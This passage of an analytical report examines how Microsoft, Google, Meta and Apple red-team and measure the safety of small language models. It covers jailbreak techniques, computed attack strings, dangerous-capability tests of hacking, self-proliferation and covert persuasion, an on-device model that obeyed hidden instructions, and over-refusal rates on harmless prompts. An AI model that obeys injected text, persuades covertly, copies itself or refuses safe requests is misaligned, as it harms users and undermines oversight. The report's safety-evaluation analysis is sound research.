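| Phi-4, December 2024 | Public preference sets, as for Phi-3, and in-house sets | Two-week exercise | Behaviour similar to Phi-3; more training on the risks found |
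| Phi-4-mini, March 2025 | Phi-3's approach, with translated data | Repeated, with new data from the findings | Fewer harmful answers outside English |
| Phi-4-multimodal, March 2025 | As for Phi-4-mini, plus spoken versions | Extensive | More vulnerable to persuasion and manipulated context |
| Phi-4-reasoning, April 2025 | Safety examples in SFT | Not mentioned in the safety section | "Minor regression" from Phi-4 |
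| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, March 2026 | Four named public sets and in-house examples | Not mentioned in the safety section | Defect rates of 1.4% for text and 4.5% for images |

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja, Behl and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters. Phi-4's DPO training had two stages, one aimed at single decisive tokens in a solution and one at whole answers. Data on safety and on avoiding made-up facts together accounted for 1 to 5 per cent of the data in each stage. Apple's 10 per cent figure covers a broader category of data, so the comparison does not show that Phi-4 had less safety training.

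The AI Red Team spent two weeks testing Phi-4, posing as both average and adversarial users in single prompts and longer conversations. It found several risky behaviours, and Microsoft responded with further rounds of safety training. The safety section does not mention a retest by the red team after this training, although Microsoft used such retests in the Phi-3 cycle to learn whether repairs had worked.

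The testers also went beyond the intermediate adversary of the Phi-3 tests by using an algorithm to compute attack strings against Phi-3-medium. These strings did not work on Phi-4, but this is a fairly weak result because anyone who downloads Phi-4 can compute strings against Phi-4 itself.

Phi-4 did worse than Phi-3 on one of Microsoft's safety measures. When a simulated user asked for harmful content, 3.6 per cent of Phi-4's replies reached the severity threshold, against 0.3 to 1.0 per cent for the Phi-3 models. But Microsoft had also replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o as the simulated user and grader. *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives the same scores for Mistral, Gemma and Llama 3 as the Phi-3 paper, so Microsoft apparently copied them without retesting those models. The increase could come from the switch to GPT-4o or from Phi-4 itself, and retesting Phi-3 with GPT-4o would have helped to tell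 which.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an outside assessment, credited Microsoft for describing the red-team results for Phi-4. It gave no credit for the safety evaluations because Microsoft had reported none for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A break-fix cycle fixes only the problems that testers look for, and the red-team categories Microsoft lists for Phi-3 also omit these risks.

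Phi-4-mini came closest to a full repeat of the Phi-3 cycle. Microsoft calls the approach "almost identical" in *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). The red team examined the model repeatedly during post-training, and Microsoft built new datasets from the team's feedback. The main change addressed the language problem. Microsoft had GPT-4o-mini translate the safety data into the main languages the model supports, and checked the translations.

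The results are consistent with translation having helped. In English, the share of harmful responses was nearly the same for Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini, at 4 and 3.75 per cent. Averaged over the other seven languages, the share fell from 6.6 to 3.9 per cent. Better general ability in those languages probably does not explain the drop, since Phi-4-mini scored lower than Phi-3.5-mini on a multilingual exam benchmark (49.3 against 55.4). Other changes to the model or its training may have contributed, and Microsoft did not train a version without the translations for comparison. Chinese remained the weakest language, with 6.25 per cent of responses harmful.

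Phi-4-multimodal adds images and speech. For speech safety, Microsoft converted its text datasets to audio with a synthetic voice. It acknowledges that these recordings left out sounds other than speech, and that it did not train the model against attacks specific to audio. The model was more likely to give undesirable answers when the red team used persuasion or manipulated the context of a conversation. Persuasion worked mostly in French and Italian, so translated safety data had not made the model equally safe in every language.

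Microsoft fixed one fault in Phi-4-multimodal without changing the model. When testers asked it to infer a sensitive trait, such as religion or a medical condition, from a speaker's voice, it did so on 27 per cent of the test prompts. A system prompt, a standing instruction that an app gives the model, cut this to 0.4 per cent. The fix is easy to apply, but it protects users only if the app maker includes the instruction.

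*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal, Awadallah et al., 2025) describes Phi-4-reasoning, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The model's SFT data covered science, mathematics, code and safety, but Microsoft still found a "minor regression" from Phi-4 in simulated conversations that tested for harmful content, successful attacks and leaks of protected material. The text gives no figures to support calling the regression minor.

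Part of the regression could be a measurement error. Microsoft says that an automated grader may mistake a reasoning model's repetition of the question or its discussion of hypothetical cases for harmful content, or may overlook real harm in a long text. Microsoft also tested whether the model could recognise toxic statements about groups of people. Accuracy on toxic statements rose from 72.6 per cent for Phi-4 to 86.7 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning, but accuracy on neutral statements fell from 90.0 to 84.7 per cent, meaning that the newer model mislabelled neutral statements more often. This test measures recognition, so the improvement cannot make up for a regression in what the model writes.

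Microsoft built its 2026 model, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, on Phi-4-reasoning, so it started with whatever safe behaviour its predecessor had. New safety training came mainly in the final phase, which also taught the model to handle long documents and several images at once. According to *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, this phase used 3.2 million of the 68 million training examples, or under 5 per cent, and only some of those were safety examples. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, was about a thirtieth of the rate in the main phase. Late training at a low learning rate can adjust a model's behaviour with little damage to its other skills. It may also leave weaknesses from the main phase in place, and the larger share of harmful answers to images is a reason to check for them.

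Microsoft names four public datasets for this safety training: Hateful Memes, VLGuard, Think-in-Safety and WildGuard. This helps anyone who wants to reproduce the work or test the model on data it has not seen. Microsoft had included VLGuard among the tests it used to compare Phi-4-multimodal with other models. A good VLGuard score would be less convincing for the 2026 model, unless Microsoft kept the test portion out of training.

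For the evaluation, Microsoft used automated red teaming on Azure, its cloud platform, and built on the safety assessment of Phi-4-reasoning. In the safety section, Microsoft mentions no human red team and no further training after the tests. It may have done both, but it describes only one round of training and automated testing there, without the repeated rounds it had considered necessary for Phi-3.

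## Red teaming, and when a test of a larger model stands in for a smaller one

Microsoft describes in some detail how its testers attacked Phi-3. Google, Meta and Apple describe their own testing more briefly. For the most serious risks, such as help with weapons, Google and Meta also rely on tests of models much larger than the ones that run on phones. Whether those tests can stand in for tests of the smaller models depends on the kind of harm.

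### Three kinds of test

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same prompts and scores the answers the same way, so developers can compare models or follow one model through training. XSTest, a public benchmark that Microsoft used for Phi-3, has 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer. However, developers using a fixed benchmark can find only the kinds of failure its designers thought to test for.

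In red teaming, testers adapt their prompts to the model's responses. If it refuses a question about making a weapon, they may rephrase the question as fiction, switch languages or work up to it over several turns. People can also judge ambiguous cases. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* gives as examples replies that would make a user uncomfortable and bad advice that a user would probably trust. But red-teaming results are hard to compare. A team that finds no failures may have tested a safe model, or may have had too little time or skill, so readers need to know who the testers were.

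A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. An uplift study typically compares people who plan an attack with the model's help to people who plan one without it. These tests measure skill, so whether a model is polite or writes insults on request doesn't show how dangerous it is by this measure.

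### What Apple, Meta and Google report

Apple's 2024 report gives the clearest description of a red-teaming task. Each tester receives a category from Apple's safety taxonomy, such as graphic violence, and one or more methods of attack. The methods include known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), persuasion, slang, emojis, typos and switching between languages. The tester writes a prompt meant to produce content from that category. If the model does not produce it, the tester can continue for a fixed number of turns. The tester then rates how harmful the output was, lists the categories it falls into and states how confident they are in the rating. Apple could use this data to publish a success rate for each category and method of attack, but it has not done so.

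Apple also automates some of its red teaming, partly by using language models to look for gaps that people might miss. It can use the prompts found this way as training or test data. Apple also red-teams individual features, using guidelines that reflect each feature's policy. Testing each feature is useful because its adapter can add weaknesses to the shared model or remove existing ones.

Apple recruited the testers from what it calls "internal and external crowds". They took part voluntarily, with a strict weekly time limit and support available around the clock, which are sensible protections for people who spend hours provoking violent or sexual text. A crowd is well suited to finding what ordinary users might come across, but less so to judging whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, which requires expertise in chemistry.

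By June 2026, Apple had moved its emphasis to languages. It says in a post that it conducts human red teaming "refined by native speakers across our supported locales", and the quality tests in the post cover 25 languages. "Refined" could mean that native speakers wrote their own attacks or that they corrected translated ones. Translated attacks would probably miss some local slurs and sensitivities. The post introduces five models, from the 3-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core to large server models. It does not specify which of them the testers attacked, so testers in a given language may have attacked an on-device model or only a server model.

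According to Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, the model card for the 1B and 3B models, the red team included experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, responsible AI and "integrity", the industry's term for dealing with abuse on a platform. Content specialists who knew particular languages and markets also took part. Meta first consulted subject-matter experts about real-world harms, then turned their advice into goals for the red team, such as extracting harmful information from the model. It used the findings to improve its benchmarks and safety training data. A team of experts also assessed risks to children, but the sessions Meta describes were for Llama 3. The card does not make clear how much of the red teaming was on the two small models.

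Google's published method for Gemma is closer to a large benchmark than to red teaming. *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describe generating many hostile prompts by machine and having people label whether each answer violated policy. These people did not attack the model themselves. For Gemma 4, Google mentions "automated and human evaluations" without explaining what the humans did.

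The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also states that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Google's Gemini models. Those have included an exercise, described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in which an outside group with specialists in biology, chemistry and logistics played malicious actors on a defined mission. The group drew as much useful information from the model as it could and used it to write a plan, which Google had graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. If Google had put Gemma 4 through the same exercise, the Gemma report would probably mention the outcome. It doesn't, so "the same evaluations" may refer only to tests for forbidden content.

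Google tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, while Meta's large-scale automated tests evaluated Llama models together with safeguards that screen prompts and answers. Low violation rates would therefore mean different things for the two companies. Meta's might be due to the safeguards, which someone who downloads the 1B model alone does not get.

| Developer and date | Who tested | How many | Languages | Model size | Published result |
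|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | Staff and outside crowds; automated attacks | Not given | Not given | Shared models and features, sizes not specified | None from red teaming |
| Apple, 2026 | Human testers, with native speakers | Not given | All supported locales | Not specified | None from red teaming |
| Meta, Llama 3.2 | Specialist red team; child-safety experts | Not given | Several, not listed | Not specified | None from red teaming |
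| Google, Gemma 3 | Human raters judging answers to synthetic prompts | Not given | Not given | Not specified | Low violation rate, no figure |
| Google, Gemma 4 | Automated and human evaluation | Not given | Not given | All five sizes | "Minimal policy violations", no figure |

Google is the only one of the three to state that its tests covered every size.

### Which models took the dangerous-capability tests

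Google published its most detailed results of this kind for Gemma 2, which came in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google reported tests of hacking, finding flaws in code, persuasion and self-proliferation only for the 27B model. Self-proliferation means a model setting up copies of itself on other machines and acquiring the resources to keep them running.

The 27B model solved 34 of 76 relatively easy hacking challenges, 1 of 13 challenges in Google's own set, and none of 13 challenges based on a commercial training site. It finished none of the ten self-proliferation tasks, the easiest of which was to install a Bitcoin wallet, but it completed 22 of their 45 intermediate steps. Google also gave Gemma 2 multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical hazards. It judged the model's knowledge to be low but did not report the scores or which model size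 it tested.

Google shortened its list of dangerous-capability tests for Gemma 3. It kept the multiple-choice questions on weapons, but again gave no scores and did not say which model size it tested. It justified the shorter list by saying that "thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". *Gemma 3 Technical Report* does not specify whether the more capable model is the largest Gemma 3 or one of the Gemini models. For Gemma 4, Google reports no separate dangerous-capability results. It says only that its testing upheld the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from advanced models.

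Gemini Nano is a similar case. In the summary of dangerous-capability tests in *Gemini* (2023), Google names Pro and Ultra as the models tested for hacking, persuasion and self-proliferation, with Gemini Advanced also tested for hacking. For weapons knowledge, it refers to "the Gemini model" without giving a size. Applying these results to Nano, which had at most 3.25 billion parameters, means inferring from a larger model to a smaller one.

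Meta openly applies test results from its larger models to its smaller ones. It describes the 1B and 3B models as "smaller and less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1". It ran uplift tests for chemical and biological weapons on the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and has "determined that such testing also applies" to the small ones. For cyberattacks, Meta studied whether the 405B model made human hackers more skilled or faster, and whether it could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. Meta's wording is a little weaker for these tests, which it "broadly" believes apply to the small models.

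Meta's card lists the risk as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but the uplift tests it describes cover only chemical and biological ones. A small model's limited knowledge is arguably least reassuring for simple explosives. The card also omits the test results, so readers have to look elsewhere for the results that the small models supposedly cannot exceed.

Apple describes no dangerous-capability test in its 2024 report or its 2026 post.

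### The argument from the larger model

Put as premises, the argument is:

1. The small model is less capable than the larger one.
2. Serious harm of this kind needs capability. A model cannot give expert help that it is unable to produce.
3. So the small model can help an attacker no more than the larger one can, and the larger model's result is an upper bound.

A test of a larger model can stand in for a test of a smaller one only if the larger model adds little to an attacker's chance of success. Uplift is the attacker's chance of success with a model minus the chance without it. If greater capability never lowers uplift, a small model's uplift is no higher than that of a more capable large one. Suppose a study finds that a 405B model raises the chance of success from 10 to 12 per cent. A 1B model from the same family should then add no more than two percentage points. But if the 405B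 model had raised the chance to 30 per cent, the 1B model could add up to 20 points, and the developer would have to test it.

There is good evidence that small models are less capable at tasks that are long or need difficult knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma 4 scores 84.3 per cent at 31B and 43.4 at E2B. On Terminal-Bench Hard, which involves working at a command line as a hacker might, the scores are 36 and 3. But in Meta's own tests of everyday writing, Llama 3.2 1B scores slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B at rewriting text (41.6 against 40.9), and the 3B model beats the 8B at summarising (19.0 against 17.2). Tests of a larger model therefore give a more credible upper bound on a small model's ability to help with nerve agents than on its ability to write phishing e-mails.

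Parameter counts are also a poor guide to capability when the models come from different years. Google says that Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. E2B does clearly better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (44.0 against 29.1), although Google DeepMind notes that the older model took the tests without a thinking mode. Google therefore could not use hacking tests on an old 27B model to show that this new 2.3B model is safe. Similarly, tests of the 2023 Gemini Pro and Ultra models can stand in for tests of the Gemini Nano version released in August 2025 only if that version is still less capable than they were. Meta has a stronger case for Llama 3.2, because it derived Llama 3.2 from the model family it had tested.

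Persuasion is a dangerous capability that may not increase steadily with general ability. *Gemma 2* reports an experiment in which chatbots secretly tried to get people to click a suspicious link, look up an e-mail address or run unfamiliar code. Gemini 1.0 Pro persuaded 43 per cent of participants to click the link, while the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra persuaded 18 per cent. Ultra did better at the other two goals. The link result may be partly noise, but a developer that had tested only Ultra and used its result as an upper limit for Pro would have underestimated Pro by 25 percentage points.

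The argument also assumes, although the three steps omit this, that the test measured what the larger model could do, including what its safety training would normally make it refuse. If a 405B model refused to discuss nerve agents with study participants, the study might show little uplift because of that training. The result would not apply to a small model with weaker refusals, or to a copy that someone had retrained to comply. Testing a version of the larger model that has no refusals would solve this.

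Google ran its Gemma 2 capability tests on the instruction-tuned models, which had already had safety training. That training probably had little effect on results from multiple-choice questions or hacking exercises, which a model has few reasons to refuse, but it could have a large effect in a study where people plan an attack with weapons. Meta's card for Llama 3.2 does not specify whether the Llama 3.1 models in its uplift tests could still refuse. Switching off filters, as Google did for Gemma 4, does not remove refusals learned in training.

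### Why refusals do not follow size

To cause harm with an answer, a model has to comply with the request and produce something usable:

chance of a usable harmful answer = chance of complying × chance that the answer is usable if the model complies

Suppose, using invented figures, that a large model complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests and a small one with 40 per cent. If a request needs rare expertise, the large model's answer might be usable half the time and the small model's 1 per cent of the time. The large model would then give usable help with 2.5 per cent of these requests and the small model with 0.4 per cent, so the small model is safer despite its weak refusals. But either model can write a message to bully a classmate. For requests like that, the rates stay at about 5 and 40 per cent, and the small model is eight times as likely to do harm. This is why a test of the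 larger model can set an upper limit on the smaller model's risk for weapons but fail to do so for harassment, hate speech or encouragement of self-harm.

Microsoft's results show that a model's refusal rate need not rise or fall steadily with its size. Of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, Phi-3-mini (3.8B) refused 150 (75.0 per cent), Phi-3-small (7B) refused 193 (96.5 per cent) and Phi-3-medium (14B) refused 158 (79.0 per cent). Chance could easily explain the eight-prompt difference between mini and medium, but not the 35-prompt difference between small and medium. A developer that used the 14B model's result for the 7B model would have badly underestimated how often the 7B model refused unsafe prompts. Phi-3-small also refused more of the harmless prompts than the other two, so part of its high score reflects general caution.

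Google's figures for Gemma 2 show no clear trend with size either. Human raters compared its answers to safety prompts with GPT-4o's, and the 2B, 9B and 27B models scored 57.5, 57.8 and 55 per cent. On two automated measures of toxic language, average toxicity rises slightly with size on RealToxicity, from 8.2 to 8.8, but falls on ToxiGen, from 48.3 to 38.4. Differences in safety training, or in what a test counts as toxic, can evidently matter more than size.

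A fixed correction for size would not have worked for Phi-3.5 either, since the mini refused fewer of the malicious Japanese prompts than the larger Phi-3.5-MoE but slightly more of the Chinese ones. Apple's first on-device model also had a weakness that tests of the server model would have missed, since it tended to obey instructions hidden in text.

Attacks can also fail to carry over from one model to another. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), an independent study, used software to develop varied attacks against Gemma models. Attacks succeeded 19.0 per cent of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7 per cent on Gemma 3 and 12.3 per cent on Gemma 4. The rise and subsequent fall appeared in all three runs, though three runs are too few to establish statistical significance. Only 2.4 per cent of the attacks developed against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4. The study compared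 generations rather than sizes, but a red team that tested a small model only with prompts that had worked on a large one could similarly miss weaknesses that only the small one has.

Meta warns that systems built on smaller models "will have a different alignment profile" from those built on larger ones, and a different balance between safety and helpfulness. Meta lists child safety as a critical risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. But writing a sexualised story about a child takes little skill, so protection depends mainly on refusals, and expert red-teaming sessions with larger Llama 3 models cannot show how often the 1B model would refuse.

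### The best reply for the developers

Google and Meta could answer that they already repeat the right tests on their smaller models. Meta relies on results from larger models for weapons and cyberattacks, where capability is the limit, and warns developers that smaller models behave differently. Google says it tested every size of Gemma 4 for forbidden content. An uplift study takes many hours of experts' time, and they would learn more from testing a larger model than from testing Llama 3.2 1B. That model scores 27.2 per cent on GPQA, where guessing among four options would score 25.

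Google (for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3) and Microsoft (for Phi-3) also argue that releasing these models adds little risk, because larger and more capable models are already available and someone who wants help with a weapon would choose one of those.

For weapons, this reply is convincing as long as the larger model is more capable and its test measured what it can do. The reply is less convincing for ordinary phone users. A teenager who asks the phone's assistant about self-harm gets whatever model the manufacturer installed, and a better model elsewhere doesn't protect them.

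Running a few hundred prompts through a 1B model takes very little time or money, so the cost of expert studies doesn't explain the lack of refusal figures for each size. Meta's card gives the 1B model's scores on 15 benchmarks, including mathematics, rewriting and tool use, and shows how quantization changed most of them, but it gives no refusal or violation rate.

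## What the published safety metrics measure

When developers publish numbers about safety, they mostly use six kinds of figure.

| Figure | What the tester counts | Out of | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Replies that break the tester's content policy | All replies to the test prompts | Lower |
| Defect rate at severity x | Replies that a grader scores x or higher for severity | All replies | Lower |
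| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | Refusals | Harmful prompts | Higher |
| Over-refusal rate | Refusals | Harmless prompts | Lower |
| Side-by-side preference | Prompts on which graders prefer one model's reply to another's | All prompts, or only those without a tie | Higher |
| Relative change | The rise or fall in another figure since an earlier model | The earlier model's figure | Depends on the figure |

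A violation rate can be lower than the share of harmful prompts that a model failed to refuse, because a model can give safe advice without refusing. A refusal normally counts as safe, however unhelpful it is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had raters grade an earlier family of models' replies to about 2,000 hostile prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. A 2 meant a mild or moderate violation and a 3 meant that the reply was safe but unhelpful, so a model that refused everything would have had a violation rate of zero.

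Microsoft's defect rate adds a scale of severity. In most of its Phi-3 conversation tests, a grader scored replies from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm), and Microsoft calculated

DR-x = replies with a severity of x or more ÷ all replies

If 80 out of 100 replies score 0, 12 score 1, 5 score 3 and 3 score 6, then DR-1 is 20 per cent, DR-3 is 8 per cent and DR-5 is 3 per cent. Microsoft reports DR-1 for some tests and DR-3 for others, so readers can compare models on the same test but not rates from different tests.

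Preference rates depend on how ties are counted. In June 2026 Apple reported that graders preferred its new AFM 3 Core to the previous on-device model on 45.6 per cent of general text prompts, and the previous model on 23.3 per cent. The other 31.1 per cent were presumably ties. For prompts with images, Apple excluded ties and reported a preference of more than 61 per cent. Excluding ties would raise the text result to 66 per cent. Preference rates also do not show whether either reply was safe, since graders may choose the less harmful of two harmful answers.

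### Two refusal rates from XSTest

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) designed *XSTest* to identify models that refuse harmless requests because of a word or a topic. They wrote 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word harmlessly ("What's the best way to gut a fish?"), while others ask about historical events or the private details of fictional characters. They then changed as few words as possible to make unsafe counterparts, for example by turning a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. There are only 200 unsafe prompts because, in four of the ten types, each unsafe prompt is the counterpart of two safe ones.

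Microsoft ran XSTest on the Phi-3 models and four others. It published the results as rates, which convert to these counts:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 50 | 58 | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 7 | 66 | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 42 | 31 | 12.4% |
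| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 1.5% | 197 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 9 | 54 | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 37 | 6 | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 192 | 2 | 0.8% |

A program can easily get a perfect score on either rate alone. One that refused every prompt would refuse all 200 unsafe prompts, and one that never refused would have no over-refusals. Phi-3-small refuses the most unsafe prompts of any model in the table, but it also refuses the most safe ones.

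Which model is preferable depends on how often people make harmful requests. If an app received 1,000 requests like those in XSTest, 900 of them harmless and 100 harmful, Phi-3-small would answer 3 or 4 of the harmful requests and refuse about 238 of the harmless ones. Llama 3 would answer 18 or 19 harmful requests and refuse about 22 harmless ones. Choosing Phi-3-small would prevent about 15 answers to harmful requests but add about 216 needless refusals. That tradeoff might suit a children's app but not an app for crime writers.

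Microsoft describes a trade-off between refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones in all the models it tested. But Llama 3 refused more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-mini or Phi-3-medium and far fewer safe ones, so those two Phi models could have improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes Llama 3 as slightly better than Phi-3-medium. That is fair for unsafe prompts, but Phi-3-medium refused five times as many safe prompts as Llama 3.

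The refusal rates on unsafe prompts are imprecise because they are based on only 200 prompts. The usual estimate of the standard error for a proportion p from n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Phi-3-mini this is √(0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 3.1 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the refusal rate is 75 per cent, give or take 6 points. Llama 3's rate is 6.5 points higher, but the margin of error for the difference is about 8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might settle this, because both models answered the same prompts. Llama 3's 20.8-point advantage on safe prompts is much too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is less than 6 points.

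The formula treats the safe prompts as a random sample, but Röttger and colleagues wrote them by hand to resemble dangerous requests, so Phi-3-mini would almost certainly refuse far fewer than 23 per cent of the harmless requests people make in ordinary use. Each unsafe prompt in XSTest is a single English question with no attempt at a jailbreak. Röttger and colleagues caution that the unsafe prompts are not a comprehensive test of safety. They wrote them mainly to expose models that do well on safe prompts by complying with everything.

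A refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues read every reply and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model declines and then answers anyway. Llama 2 70B, used without a system prompt, fully refused 14 per cent of the safe prompts and partially refused another 15.6 per cent, so its over-refusal rate is either 14 or about 30 per cent, depending on whether partial refusals count. Microsoft does not explain how it treated partial refusals or who judged the XSTest replies. Röttger and colleagues found that Mistral 7B fully refused two safe prompts and partially refused two more. Microsoft's figure for Mistral also works out at two refusals, which suggests it counted only full refusals, although it may have tested a different version of the model.

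System prompts can also change refusal rates. When Röttger and colleagues gave Mistral a system prompt meant to make it safer, the share of safe prompts it fully refused rose from 0.8 to 9.6 per cent. An app maker who adds such a system prompt to a small model can't rely on refusal rates measured without it.

### Defect rates in simulated conversations

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI* (Magooda, Helyar et al., 2023) describes the method behind Microsoft's simulated conversations. Experts on a type of harm write a template for a user's character and aims, with blanks for details such as the topic. Software fills in the blanks, and GPT-4 plays the user and then grades the conversation, following guidelines that contain the experts' definition of the harm and some graded examples.

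Microsoft tested the safety of Phi-3 in five scenarios. It reports grounding as an average score from 0 (fully based on the text provided) to 4 (not based on it at all), and the others as defect rates. Lower is better for both measures.

| Scenario | Phi-2 | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding (average) | 1.481 | 0.603 | 0.299 | 0.213 | 0.679 | 0.328 | 0.935 |
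| Reproducing protected content (DR-1) | 24.0% | 24.0% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 38.3% | 37.3% | 56.2% |
| Writing harmful content (DR-3) | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Summarising harmful content (DR-3) | 14.4% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.2% | 10.3% | 8.2% | 22.3% |
| Jailbreak (DR-1) | 15.0% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 13.0% | 15.6% |

Llama 3 scored better than all three Phi-3 models on the test of summarising harmful content, where a lower score is better. It also stayed closer to the provided text than Phi-3-mini. Microsoft judged Phi-3-mini's 10.0 per cent for summarising comparable to Llama 3's 8.2 per cent. Whether that is right depends on the number of conversations, which Microsoft does not give. With 1,000 conversations per model, the margin of error for the difference would be about 2.5 points, and the gap could be chance. With 5,000, it would be about 1.1 points,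 and the gap would probably be real.

Low defect rates for writing harmful content don't show that a model refuses most harmful requests. Phi-2 refused only 3 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, yet only 2.9 per cent of its replies in this scenario counted as defects. Perhaps many of its replies were too mild or too muddled to reach a severity of 3, or perhaps the simulated users did not push very hard. Phi-3-mini's rate of 0.7 per cent is good relative to Phi-2's, but it does not mean that 99.3 per cent of harmful requests fail. Magooda and colleagues say that defect rates from their method are relative measurements, and that a rate of zero means only that the model failed none of the tests in the current set.

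Phi-3's largest lead over other companies' models is in avoiding reproducing protected content. Its models had defect rates of about 25 per cent, compared with 37 to 56 per cent for the others. Safety training is probably not the main reason, since Phi-2 had the same rate as Phi-3-mini. Microsoft trains Phi models largely on selected and synthetic text, so they may have memorised fewer songs and books.

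The jailbreak rate may combine failures of very different seriousness. When Magooda and colleagues tried the method on three unnamed models, attempts to get adult content succeeded 1 per cent of the time, attempts to make the model promote illegal activities about 4 per cent, and attempts to make it reveal its own instructions between 51 and 79 per cent. If the Phi-3 test used a similar mixture, most of its jailbreak defects could be leaked instructions, which are a much smaller problem for a phone user than advice on committing a crime.

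GPT-4's reliability as a grader is also uncertain. Magooda and colleagues compared its scores for grounding with people's scores on 266 examples, using a scale from 1 to 5. The scores matched exactly in 60 per cent of cases and were within one point of each other in 80.5 per cent. They had not yet measured how often people agree with each other on this task. If people often disagree too, 60 per cent is a better result than it seems. They made similar comparisons for other harms but give figures only for grounding.

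Grading errors matter most when real defects are rare. If 1 per cent of replies are harmful, and the grader catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the measured defect rate will be about 1.8 per cent, and more than half of the flagged replies will be harmless. A difference between defect rates of 0.7 and 1.3 per cent could come from how GPT-4 grades the two models' writing styles. People would have to read a sample of the flagged replies to rule this out.

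An accurate summary of a hateful message has to mention something hateful, and a grader in the summarisation test who scores the summary alone may call that a defect. Apple (2024), in the post that introduced its first models, instead tested whether the summary amplified sensitive content. Its summarisation adapter avoided this in over 99 per cent of test cases written to provoke it. Because the criteria differ, Apple's under 1 per cent and Phi-3-mini's 10 per cent do not show that Apple's summaries were ten times safer. For a feature that summarises a user's own messages, Apple's criterion seems better, because people need to know when they have received a threat.

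### Recognising harm and writing it

Microsoft also reports scores for Phi-3 on DecodingTrust, a collection of tests on subjects such as stereotypes, ethics, fairness and privacy. In most of these tests, the model has to recognise a problem in existing text. Microsoft cautions in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* that the scores mainly show how well a model detects harmful content and do not measure what it generates. The same applies to Microsoft's use of ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 machine-written prompts for detecting subtle hate speech.

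A model can be good at recognizing harmful text but bad at refusing unsafe prompts, or the reverse. Gemma 7B had the lowest ToxiGen score of the six models that Microsoft tested, 0.572, but it refused 191 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. Mistral 7B scored 0.990 at identifying stereotypes, slightly above Phi-3-mini's 0.983, but refused only 8 of the unsafe prompts. Within the Phi-3 family, ToxiGen scores rise with size, from 0.764 for the mini to 0.855 for the medium, but the middle-sized 7B model refused the most unsafe prompts. Recognition scores are useful for choosing a small model to screen comments, but they are poor evidence that the model will refuse to write an abusive comment.

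The privacy test in DecodingTrust measures how likely a model is to put personal details such as phone numbers into its replies. On this test, where higher scores are better, Phi-3-small scored 0.993 and Phi-3-medium scored 0.824.

Developers can use the same dataset to test different skills. Google used ToxiGen to measure toxic language in its Gemma 2 report, so a lower score was better, but in Microsoft's paper a higher ToxiGen score is better.

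### Change since an earlier model

A relative change can be accurate and still give a poor picture of a model. Phi-3-mini's defect rate for writing harmful content was 76 per cent lower than Phi-2's, but Phi-3-mini also refused 58 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 1 for Phi-2. Microsoft published both sets of figures. However, it gives no over-refusal rates from before its break-fix cycle, so readers cannot tell whether the 75 per cent reduction it credits to that cycle was accompanied by more refusals of safe prompts.

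Google DeepMind's card for Gemma 4 reports "major" improvements over Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n, on both text-only prompts and prompts with images. Like Microsoft's 75 per cent reduction, these improvements are hard to interpret without a starting rate, and Google had said only that Gemma 3's violation rate was low.

In its 2026 post, Apple says its latest models show "significant progress" in following its responsible AI principles. It gives percentages for graders' preferences on general text, images and dictation, but none for safety.

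### The same models under two testers

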